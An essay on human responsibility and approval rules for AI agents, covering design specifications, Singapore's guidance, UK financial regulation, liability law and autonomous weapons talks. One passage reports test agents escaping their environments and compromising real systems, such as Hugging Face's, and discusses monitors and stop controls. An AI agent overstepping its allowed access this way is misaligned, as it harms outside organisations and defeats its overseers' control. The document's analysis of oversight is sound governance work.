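Lavi's example is an online platform whose AI system proposes to disable an account. The account has repeated automated flags, a suspicious history and activity that resembles known abuse, and the model is confident. But nobody has ruled out a compromised device or coordinated false reports. A system that relied on a score would disable the account, whereas one that followed the Right-to-Act rule would escalate the case or request information. The example is hypothetical, and Lavi does not report a trial.

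The rule doesn't require human involvement. Lavi lists authority, justification and reversibility among the possible conditions but leaves each domain to define them, and does not specify who receives an escalated case. If a drafter leaves out human approval, software can meet every condition by itself.

### Human confirmation in AgenticOS

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rule about responsible people. Published in June by a team mostly from the Chinese technology company Tencent, it is a conceptual design for an operating system for AI agents. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the files, websites and tools it needs and the actions a person must confirm, which can include sending an email, deploying a service or transferring funds. If the manifest does not mention uploading files, the agent has no command for doing so.

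When the agent reaches a confirmation point, the *RequestHumanApproval* function interrupts it. The user, or an owner within the organisation, can then check whether the action fits their intent, their risk tolerance and the business context. The system records the result, who confirmed, the scope of the confirmation and the policy version in force.

Zhao and colleagues want agents to carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically, but to get explicit confirmation before actions that are high-risk, irreversible or create a real-world commitment. They argue that a system can restrict what an agent does but cannot take over final responsibility for a contract, a transfer of funds or a decision to follow medical advice, so an identifiable person must authorise these decisions.

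The record would let an investigator find that person, which neither LERA nor Right-to-Act guarantees. But being named in a log does not by itself make someone answerable. If an assistant confirmed a transfer on behalf of a finance director, for instance, the record would name the assistant. Zhao and colleagues also do not specify how long a confirmation lasts.

### One bank transfer from proposal to record

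A genuine approval can apply to the wrong action if the details change afterwards. Wu, Zhang and Wang, who work at a security company in Chengdu, China, address this in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (September 2026). Their specification, EBL-Core, uses a permission that covers one exact action and works only once.

Their worked example transfers 7,500 USDC, a digital token tied to the US dollar. The same steps and amounts would work for an ordinary bank transfer in dollars:

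1. **Request.** A company's treasury department asks for a transfer of at most $10,000 to Alice, an approved recipient. The request is valid for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
2. **Proposal.** The agent proposes a transfer of $7,500 to Alice with a fee of at most $25. It has to fill in every detail that matters, so it cannot choose the recipient or amount later.
3. **Conditions.** The company's root policy limits transfers to $10,000 and requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money. Its operational policy lowers the limit to $9,000 and requires approval from a set number of approvers.
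4. **Approval.** The approvers consent to this exact transfer, and the system keeps a record of their approval.
5. **Decision.** Software checks the transfer against both policies and all three pieces of evidence. It then produces a release contract, which records the decision, the inputs behind it and the time limit. The contract does not itself allow anyone to send the money.
6. **Grant.** A separate step issues an execution grant, the actual permission to make this transfer once.
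7. **Recheck.** Just before the money moves, the system confirms that the transfer, policies, evidence and relevant circumstances are unchanged, that the evidence and time limit are still valid, and that nobody has used or revoked the grant.
8. **Execution.** The system sends the money and marks the grant as used in one indivisible step.

To detect changes, the software writes the details of the transfer in a standard form and computes a short code from them. The same details always give the same code, and finding different details that give that code is practically impossible. If the recipient changes from Alice to Bob, the new code does not match the one in the grant, so the software stops the transfer.

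In the example, the software decides 100 seconds after the request becomes valid. The company therefore has at most 15 minutes to use the grant, and less if any of the evidence expires sooner.

The operational policy can add requirements to the root policy but cannot weaken it, so a department can lower the $10,000 limit but not raise it. In this example, however, the requirement for human approval is in the operational policy. The company could adopt a new operational policy without it, and later transfers would then go ahead without human approval and still comply with the specification. A drafter who wants human approval to be mandatory should put that requirement in the root policy.

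The release contract is useful evidence of why the system permitted the transfer, but it does not show that the money arrived. The company also needs the final state of the grant and a confirmation from the bank. If it wants to hold someone responsible for the transfer, its approval record should name the approvers, as the AgenticOS record does.

### When an approval should lapse

People approve an action based on particular facts. If the recipient of a payment could change after approval, the finance manager who approved it might have to answer for paying someone she had never heard of. If her approval lapses when such facts change, she is responsible only for the payment she considered.

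The evidence behind an approval can matter as much as the payment details. Suppose the manager approves the $7,500 because the warehouse has reported that the goods arrived. An hour later, the warehouse discovers that the boxes are empty. The amount and recipient are the same, but the reason for paying is gone. The approval can lapse automatically only if the system rechecks the warehouse report.

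Wu and colleagues make a grant unusable after any change to the exact action, the policy versions, the evidence or the relevant circumstances. The software then has to make a new decision, but it does not always need a new human approval:

| What changes after approval | Can the company still use the grant? | Should a person approve again? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount rises to $8,000 | No | Yes, because the approvers considered $7,500 |
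| The recipient becomes Bob | No | Yes |
| The approval passes its time limit | No | Yes |
| The warehouse withdraws its report | No, if the report was part of the evidence | Yes, if the company still wants to pay |
| The company lowers its limit from $9,000 to $8,000 | No | Probably not, because software can check the new limit |
| An unrelated payment changes the account balance | No, if the system recorded the exact balance | No, provided there is still enough money |

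The last case shows how an approval rule can become too strict. On a busy account, a grant that depends on the exact balance could lapse within seconds. If each lapse sent the transfer back to the manager, she would get repeated requests for the same payment and might reasonably stop reading them. The designer could instead record only whether the balance is high enough, which changes much less often.

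Paying $7,000 instead of the approved $7,500 risks less money, but it might leave an invoice partly unpaid and lead to a late fee. Under the basic specification, the smaller payment also needs a new decision, because a grant covers exactly one action. Wu and colleagues leave permissions for a range of actions to a future extension. A company that wants its agent to make any payment up to $7,500 needs authorised limits and a person responsible for them.

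Each approval should also expire once it is used. An agent that loses its connection just after sending a payment may assume the payment failed and try again. A single-use approval blocks the second attempt. The system must send the money and mark the approval as used in one indivisible step, because otherwise two requests might both go through on the same approval. This is easier within one program than between a company's computers and its bank's, where a lost connection can leave the company unsure whether the money was sent.

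### Tests of the execution grant

Wu and colleagues tested these rules in a small program that simulated transfers. The program gave the expected result in all 34 tests of individual decisions and in all 15 tests of later events, such as expiry or a change of policy. They also ran 100 trials in which they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no transfer went ahead after a revocation.

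This is more evidence than the other designs have, but it concerns only the software. No real money moved and no people approved anything. The program that made the decisions and the program that verified them came from the same team and shared some code, so both could contain the same mistake.

The tests also can't show that an approval was informed. If the agent misunderstood the original request and named the wrong supplier from the start, every later check could match and the money would still go to that supplier. Wu and colleagues' design can detect that a recipient has changed since the request, but they acknowledge that it relies on other evidence to show that the original recipient was wrong.

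### What each design requires and records

| Design | What must hold before the action | Must a person decide? | What it records | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERA | A valid signal from the judgment layer | Unclear; software may contribute to the judgment | Not specified | None |
| WRS | No constraint violated | No, and human approval cannot lift a veto | Whether the action was permitted, and the constraints behind the result | None |
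| Right-to-Act | Every required condition | Only if a condition requires it | The conditions that held or failed, though the format is open | None; one hypothetical case |
| Execution grant | An unused grant for the exact action, with every condition still valid | Only if a policy requires approval | The action, policies, evidence, decision and time limit | Simulated transfers |
| AgenticOS | Human confirmation, for high-risk actions | Yes, for high-risk actions | The result, confirmer, scope and policy version | None |

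A drafter could combine the last two. The execution grant would ensure that the company carried out exactly what the person approved, and the AgenticOS record would identify that person.

### When blocking causes harm

Blocking is a sensible default for most transfers because the company can usually pay later. Liu makes the much broader claim about WRS that no harm occurs if execution is blocked. This is false for an overloaded power line and for a gas leak, where gas keeps escaping while an agent waits for approval to close a valve.

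Whether to wait depends on what the approver is likely to prevent and what the delay will cost. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *q* the chance that the approver notices, and *H* the harm that a wrong action would do. Let *T* be the waiting time and *h* the harm per minute of delaying a correct action. Ignoring the cost of the approver's time, waiting reduces expected harm only if

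*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *T*.

Suppose 1% of $7,500 transfers are wrong and would lose the whole amount, and the approver catches half of them. Approval then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $7,500 = $37.50 per transfer. If a few minutes' delay costs almost nothing, approval is worthwhile as long as the approver's time costs less than $37.50 per transfer.

The gas valve gives the opposite result. Suppose 5% of alerts are false, an unnecessary shutdown costs €20,000, and the approver catches 80% of false alerts. Waiting saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × €20,000 = €800 per alert. But if a real leak causes €10,000 of damage per minute and the approver takes two minutes, waiting costs an average of 0.95 × €10,000 × 2 = €19,000 per alert. Any real leaks the approver wrongly dismissed would add to that cost.

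LERA deliberately trades speed for safety and accountability, which Liu argues matter more when consequences are irreversible. This argument is persuasive when speed only saves money, but much less so when delay is itself dangerous, because speed is then part of safety.

LERA's faster process for reversible, lower-risk actions would exclude many emergency actions. For example, venting gas to prevent an explosion is irreversible and may be risky, but waiting may be worse. An emergency exception should therefore depend on the harm delay would cause to people or property, unlike the exception in California's SB 833.

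A company could authorise the agent in advance to close the gas valve whenever two independent sensors detect a leak. A named engineer would be responsible for that condition and review each closure afterwards. This would satisfy a rule that requires a responsible person, but not a rule that requires prior approval of every action.

An execution grant issued in advance would probably not work here. The grant depends on the circumstances at the time of the decision, so one issued while the pressure was normal could become unusable when the pressure dropped, just as the agent needed it. Wu and colleagues also require a new decision for any recovery action that a system proposes in place of the original action. The company would need to write a policy beforehand that lets software make this decision within seconds, without waiting for approval.

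Other cases allow a temporary measure while a person decides. Lavi's platform might be right to delay disabling an account, but a fraudster could find new victims during each hour of delay. Meanwhile, the platform could stop the account from contacting new people, which is easier to reverse than a suspension. In Lavi's system, this restriction would count as a separate decision with its own conditions.

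A rule also has to specify what happens when the approver does not answer. A transfer awaiting approval can usually stay blocked overnight. Waiting is more harmful if the agent has held back a whole payroll because of one suspicious bank account, since hundreds of employees may then miss their rent. The rule could require the agent to release the unaffected wages and call a second approver about the suspicious account.

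Shavit and colleagues similarly noted that switching off a malfunctioning agent could do more harm than good if it was helping in a life-threatening emergency. They suggested that agents prepare a fallback before they act. In their example, an agent stops after sending two of five meeting invitations, and a script prepared beforehand notifies the two recipients that the meeting may not happen. A blocked gas valve would need a stronger fallback, such as an evacuation alarm.

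WRS does not settle how to handle emergencies. Liu refers readers to a companion specification for emergency overrides and lists "emergency governance interfaces" as future work. Liu also writes that nobody incurs responsibility for real-world harm when an action is blocked. If a veto keeps the gas valve open and the building explodes, nobody would be responsible for the veto. A responsibility rule should make someone responsible for the blocking conditions as well as for the actions they allow. That person would need records of how long each blocked action waited and what happened in the meantime, but Liu does not list either among the contents of the WRS log.

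## Choosing who is responsible

A rule can require that someone answer for an AI agent's action without settling who that person is. Suppose a home insurer uses an agent to decide claims. After a kitchen fire, a family claims £180,000 to rebuild their house. The agent misreads an exclusion in the policy and proposes to refuse. A claims handler approves the refusal, and the family spends the winter in a flat they can't afford. At least four parties could be made to answer for this:

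| Candidate | What they know | What they can stop | What they can be made to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler, who approves the refusal | This claim, as far as the screen and the file show it | This refusal | How carefully they checked it |
| Head of claims, who sets the authorised limits | The pattern across thousands of claims, if someone reports it | Whole classes of refusal | The limits, and the refusals they allow |
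| Chief operating officer, a senior manager | The business case, the test results and reports from staff | The agent as a whole | Whether the insurer introduced and supervised the agent with reasonable care |
| Developer | How it built the agent and how the agent failed in tests | A faulty version, by correcting or withdrawing it | Defects, and what it told the insurer about them |

Only the handler could have stopped this family's claim from being refused, because nobody else saw the refusal before it went out. But suppose the agent makes the same mistake in 400 claims shared among 50 handlers. Each handler sees about eight over several months and may assume each is a one-off. The head of claims can see all 400 if somebody compiles the figures, and can stop the agent from using that exclusion.

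The chief operating officer can switch the agent off or pay for more handlers, but will rarely hear about an individual claim until the family complains. The developer can correct the error for every insurer that uses the agent, but may never have seen this insurer's policy wording. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent as working within instructions from both its developer and its user, neither of whom can fully predict what it will do.

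### Singapore's division of duties

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority divides the work among several groups instead of picking one candidate. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It treats those organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, as accountable for what the agents do. Within an organisation, it suggests this allocation:

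- Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections and regularly try to break them.
- Users follow the organisation's policies, attend training and report faults.

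At the insurer, the chief operating officer and the head of claims belong to the first group, and the handler belongs to the last. If an outside company supplies the agent, IMDA advises the insurer to clarify each party's obligations in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

This allocation covers people's work before and during deployment, but it doesn't settle who has to explain the refusal to the family. IMDA suggests linking each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Only the human user is a person, so a drafter who wants a responsible person would have to require that every link end with a named human.

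IMDA also has a useful rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the handler may settle claims only up to £10,000, an agent acting on her behalf may not decide one for £180,000. The organisation should record each delegation so that an investigator can trace the agent's authority back to someone who had it.

IMDA added case studies in a May 2026 revision. In one, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Subject specialists check and approve each draft, while a separate role, the "use case owner", remains accountable for responsible use of the application and for ensuring suitable human oversight. The case study doesn't report how these roles worked after a serious mistake.

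In another case study, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, owns the authorised limits for an agent that runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the caps on expenses and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director doesn't need to approve each salary, but the ceiling wouldn't stop the agent from underpaying an employee. If that happened, it would be fair to ask the director why the limits included no check on individual salaries.

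### Where Singapore wants a human to approve

Alongside this division of duties, IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. It gives four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in health care or law, and anything that may trigger liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
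- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Refusing the fire claim would probably count as high-stakes. The category for irreversible actions is too broad if a company applies it literally, since a customer-service agent sends communications all day. But IMDA says only that checkpoints "can include" these categories, and elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so a company can add its own thresholds. Checkpoints for unusual behaviour help with cases nobody thought to list, but they depend on software detecting the behaviour, and a wrong refusal on a standard form looks normal.

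IMDA's revised framework includes an example from Dayos, a software company, of how a business might apply checkpoints. Dayos scored each type of IT support request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

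Dayos puts requests for access in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but an intruder who had access for an hour may have copied files, which the company can't undo, and the next audit could be two weeks away.

### Financial regulators and overall accountability

Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested in May that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

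Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that it "is unlikely to be realistic" to have a person involved every time an agent acts (Seers, 2026). She added that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, and that the Bank was considering circuit breakers that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. About 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, according to a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, although trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks.

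Banks and insurers had made a similar point at three Bank of England meetings in late 2025 (Bank of England, 2026). Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of AI systems. They have an interest in this because human approval costs them money, but their argument about scale could still be right.

Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes an official, Merkeviciute, who thinks humans should check the results when a bank uses AI for credit assessments. She wants these checks at many points along a chain of AI processes, not only at the end.

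Human responsibility and human-in-the-loop rules are more similar than they first appear. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a non-binding consultation report from June, treats human approval of every decision as one option among several. That option might suit health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. For highly autonomous agents, the report proposes a human in command. It also suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value.

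The report also recommends documenting which staff are responsible at each stage of a system's life, and assigning monitoring to people who did not design the system. Even if machines do most of the monitoring, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". That phrase doesn't specify which individuals, but British financial regulation does, at least for the largest decisions.

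### The UK senior managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers, because responsibility for bad decisions had spread across committees. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime was meant to solve this. It began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, must approve the person before they take the job.

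If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, for example, the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed move to new computer systems. He had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI developer's assurances without testing them could be in a similar position.

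No senior manager role is dedicated to AI, and the two regulators have told Parliament that they don't think one is necessary. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the focus will usually be on the chief operations role, which normally covers technology, and the chief risk role. But managers who run claims, lending or complaints are also responsible for what AI does in their own areas. The firm doubts that they could avoid that responsibility by pointing to the colleague in charge of IT.

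Addleshaw Goddard infers from earlier cases that "reasonable steps" include thinking carefully about what a tool is for, understanding what it depends on, testing it before approval and monitoring its performance. It then imagines a manager who does all this. The manager has been warned that the technology may sometimes behave unexpectedly, takes imperfect precautions and introduces it after a successful pilot. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable.

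If the tool handled 40,000 customers, 2,000 would have suffered serious harm with no individual at fault. The company might still have to compensate them, but the regime penalises managers for their conduct, not for results. This seems fair for fines and bans. The regime also gives managers a continuing duty, because a decision that was reasonable after the pilot may stop being reasonable once the first hundred complaints arrive.

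Senior managers also have to understand enough to take reasonable steps. In an October 2025 UK Parliament evidence session, a Bank of England witness cited a survey in which only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used. Making managers responsible gives them a reason to learn about a tool they don't understand or refuse to use it, though some may also refuse useful tools. Parliament's Treasury Committee appears to have heard that fear of personal liability was discouraging adoption in some areas, and in January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on what senior managers must do. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the FCA has consistently preferred existing frameworks to AI-specific rules.

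The regime meets Kun's test for accountability better than a name in a log does, because a regulator can demand information from the manager, question it and impose a penalty. The family with the fire claim can't start that process themselves. They can complain to the insurer and then to an ombudsman, but those complaints are against the insurer, not the manager.

### Prior authorisation without approval of every step

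Several AI companies had to ask who was in charge of their own agents in 2026, after agents in cybersecurity tests reached real systems. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a study from September, compares three sets of incidents:

- OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the company's research infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
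- Anthropic's models attacked real systems because a third party's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions described it as offline.
- Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations with a guessed password or publicly exposed credentials. Google said it stopped in all three cases, but by then it already had access.

Raftari proposes that before an agent can affect an external system, a named person or an accountable role in the organisation must meet four conditions. They must approve the scope of what the agent may do, know how its actions are observed, have a practical way to stop it, and accept responsibility for investigating and repairing any harm. Every consequential action must be traceable to this authorisation, but a person does not have to approve each routine tool call, such as a request to open a web page.

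The time needed for human approval is a reason to prefer this arrangement. Anthropic's review of its incidents covered 141,006 test sessions. Approving each session once, at ten minutes per session, would have taken a reviewer about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. Approving every command would have taken far longer.

For each test, Raftari would have the AI company name a program owner and the outside evaluator name an owner of the test environment. A security lead could stop the test, and an incident lead would notify the people affected and organise repairs. In the Anthropic case, the environment owner would have had to confirm that the system was offline. In the OpenAI case, monitoring on 27 June detected agents scanning for ways into other systems, but nobody stopped the evaluation, and the agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later. A security lead with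 clear authority might have ended the test in time if they had also recognised how serious the scanning was.

A signature alone would not have stopped any of these agents. Raftari therefore proposes separate software that compares each consequential action with the signed scope and blocks anything outside it. The proposal is untested, and it makes people answerable only for "foreseeable effects", so they could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Allowing a "role" instead of a named person also creates a small gap, because a role can be vacant. A drafter could close this gap by requiring the record to name whoever held the role when the agent acted.

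### The moral crumple zone

Anyone who names a responsible person in advance may also be choosing whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in 2019, and her phrase "moral crumple zone" is the one Chiodo and colleagues applied to the Uber test driver. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator can protect a company by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for, and much of the blame fell on them.

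The claims handler could easily become a crumple zone, because her name is on the refusal and she had the power to stop it. But the developer made the error, the head of claims let the agent use the exclusion, and someone decided how many claims she had to review each day.

There is some evidence that employees already answer for decisions they don't control. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in health care, finance and management who regularly used AI to support decisions. Some workers used the AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. For others, the AI acted like a manager, and they had to justify any departure from its schedule. In a third arrangement, which the researchers call an arbiter, the AI made a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker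 had to explain it to the customer.

The researchers found the largest gap between accountability and authority in the arbiter arrangement. Workers needed explanations they could pass on, and a way to report facts the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. The researchers interviewed a small group, chosen for contrast, that included no managers, developers or customers. The interviews show that people have to defend decisions they can't change, but don't measure how often employers punish them for the AI's mistakes.

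A larger field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, which SmarterArticles also summarises, covered banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. Employees who had to explain decisions often came under pressure to go along with the AI, unless they could still learn something from whoever received the explanations. This is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because a handler who must defend every refusal to customers may come to believe her own explanations and stop looking for mistakes.

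### Matching the duty to the person's authority

One reply to Elish's objection is to hold people responsible only for what they had the knowledge, time and power to affect. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that someone must have the power to suspend a system, require further review and accept responsibility when things go wrong.

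Under this approach, the handler would be responsible for reading the policy and the fire report with reasonable care. She would not be responsible for the other 399 refusals or for a workload that left her two minutes per claim. The head of claims would be responsible for the limits, and the chief operating officer for the decision to introduce the agent and for the reports that should have revealed the problem.

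But if a person's duties shrink with their authority, a company can protect its executives by keeping them uninformed. The UK regime limits this tactic, since failing to find out may be a failure to take reasonable steps. For some harms, nobody may have had enough authority to be held responsible, which brings back the responsibility gap.

A drafter can deal with both difficulties by requiring that authority be checked before the agent acts, because after the harm a lack of authority would only serve as an excuse. The agent could not take a given kind of high-consequence action until the organisation had named someone with the information and power to control it. If the insurer could find nobody who both understood and could change how the agent interpreted exclusions, the agent would have to leave those refusals to people.

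### Sharing responsibility along the chain

The other reply is to share responsibility among everyone who contributed. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed, according to SmarterArticles. This question is fairly easy to agree on, because people who think an agent should not carry responsibility can still disagree about which human should.

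The article about the panel recommends naming an accountable human for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility "remains shared". SmarterArticles argues that these recommendations are in tension, because a company can name a person much more easily than it can organise a shared system, and courts and newspapers will look for the name first.

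They can work together if an inquiry starts with the named person but doesn't have to end there. The head of claims, for example, could be required to give the family a full explanation. The product team and the developer would each have to give her the information she needs and answer for their own mistakes. Without those supporting duties, she would be in much the same position as the worker who has to explain a loan decision that an AI made.

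Sharing responsibility risks what a framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost as work passes through the steps of a process. At the insurer, one agent might summarise the fire report, another interpret the policy and a third write the refusal. The teams behind the first and third could show that their agents worked correctly, and the team behind the second could blame an ambiguous summary. A written allocation like Singapore's could produce the same result if it made each team responsible for its own task but nobody responsible for the whole process. It should therefore name one default owner to answer for anything it doesn't assign to someone else.

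### How liability changes the choice

Liability affects whether a company has a reason to choose someone with real control. A company that can avoid paying by blaming an employee has an incentive to put a junior person at the last step, while one that has to pay regardless gains more by giving the job to someone who can prevent the harm.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the AI's autonomy for the harm. If the insurer were in California, the family would still have to prove their case, and the defendants could still argue that they had not caused the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore does little to stop a developer from blaming the handler.

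The handler would rarely have to pay compensation herself, because employers are normally liable for employees' carelessness at work. She is more likely to lose her job or reputation. A responsibility rule meant to protect her would need to cover discipline as well as damages.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a stronger claim against the developer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

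Suppose the kitchen fire started because an AI system overheated a gas boiler after a technician approved the system's new settings. The family could claim from the manufacturer for injuries and for damage to their home. The manufacturer could not reduce what it owed them by showing that the technician had also made a mistake, though it might recover part of the money from the technician's employer. This rule weakens the moral crumple zone because blaming the nearest person no longer saves the manufacturer from paying the family.

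The directive would not help the family with the refused insurance claim, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also excludes damage to property used only for business, so a company can't use it if its agent deletes the company's customer database. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer. An insurer that retrained its agent and put it to a new use might therefore take on some of the developer's liability along with the developer's control over the agent.

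The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the United States, would go further than AB 316, which only removes a defence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer.

Liability for unintended actions suits cases where an agent does something its user neither asked for nor allowed, such as breaking into another company's computers. It fits the fire claim less well. The insurer authorized the agent to refuse claims, so a developer could argue that the refusal was intended even though the reason was wrong. A legislature would also have to decide how far to reduce the developer's share when the deployer set careless limits. If the developer always paid the whole amount, the head of claims would have less reason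 to set careful limits.

Krook applies a similar division to criminal law. In one scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime by hiring people online who don't know what they are taking part in. The user and the workers may all have lacked criminal intent. Krook proposes holding both the user and the workers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge. People who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would face offences based on intent, and developers who cause public harm or systemic risks would face strict liability offences.

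Strict criminal liability is much harder to justify for the hired workers than for the developer. A courier who delivers a sealed package for an agent has little information and can refuse only that one delivery. Convicting the courier would make them a moral crumple zone, even if sealed packages were a well-known risk.

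## Military force: human responsibility or human control

For more than a decade, diplomats have argued over whether rules on autonomous weapons should require human responsibility or human control. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and some landmines. Suppose a commander launches 20 drones to find and destroy enemy vehicles in a valley over six hours, without a human approving each strike. If the commander must answer for whatever the drones hit, a human is responsible for every strike, but it is much less clear that a human controls every strike.

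### The 2019 guiding principles

A group of government experts drafted guiding principles in August 2019, and the member countries endorsed them that November, according to the Arms Control Association. Principle (b), as reproduced by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under the principle, states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle.

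Under the principle of human responsibility, a commander cannot blame drones for choosing the wrong target. But the principle does not specify which human is responsible or limit what that person may leave to the machine. A state could comply by naming the commander on the order and then launching 2,000 drones that choose their own targets for a month.

Another principle covers human-machine interaction. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, called it useful only as a placeholder, because it links this interaction to legal compliance but gives little guidance on how to ensure human control. The principles are also not binding.

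According to a record published by the United Nations (2019), delegations disagreed about whether autonomous weapons could create an accountability gap. Many stressed that only humans can comply with the laws of war, and one view was that human judgment has to come close in time to the attack to be meaningful.

### Why many states asked for control

One argument for requiring control is that responsibility means little without it. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned that fully autonomous weapons would leave a gap in individual criminal responsibility. If the drones in the valley destroy an ambulance, a commander who launched them in good faith may lack the knowledge and intention that a conviction usually requires. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

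The argument is convincing for criminal guilt but too broad as a general claim. A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. An army can also discipline a commander for launching drones that nobody had tested properly.

Another argument is that responsibility comes too late for the victims, since a court can convict a commander for a strike on an ambulance only after the people inside have died. Human Rights Watch also argued that autonomous weapons lack the judgment needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in unforeseen situations. If that is right, states need limits to prevent unlawful strikes, as well as someone to punish for them.

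### Human control without a human in the loop

The control that states discussed in Geneva rarely means approval of each strike. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the group of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), defines these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft therefore regulates weapons that can strike with nobody in the loop. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

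- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

Most of these are authorised limits. In the valley, the commander might allow the drones to strike only armoured vehicles, for six hours and at most ten times, and keep a signal to recall them.

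The draft covers responsibility in a separate part. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, and states must ensure individual accountability, including through a chain of human command. States should also provide understandable controls, instructions and training. These support both human control and responsibility, because a commander who does not understand the drones cannot limit them well or fairly be held responsible for them.

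The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, takes a similar view of control. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. People must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

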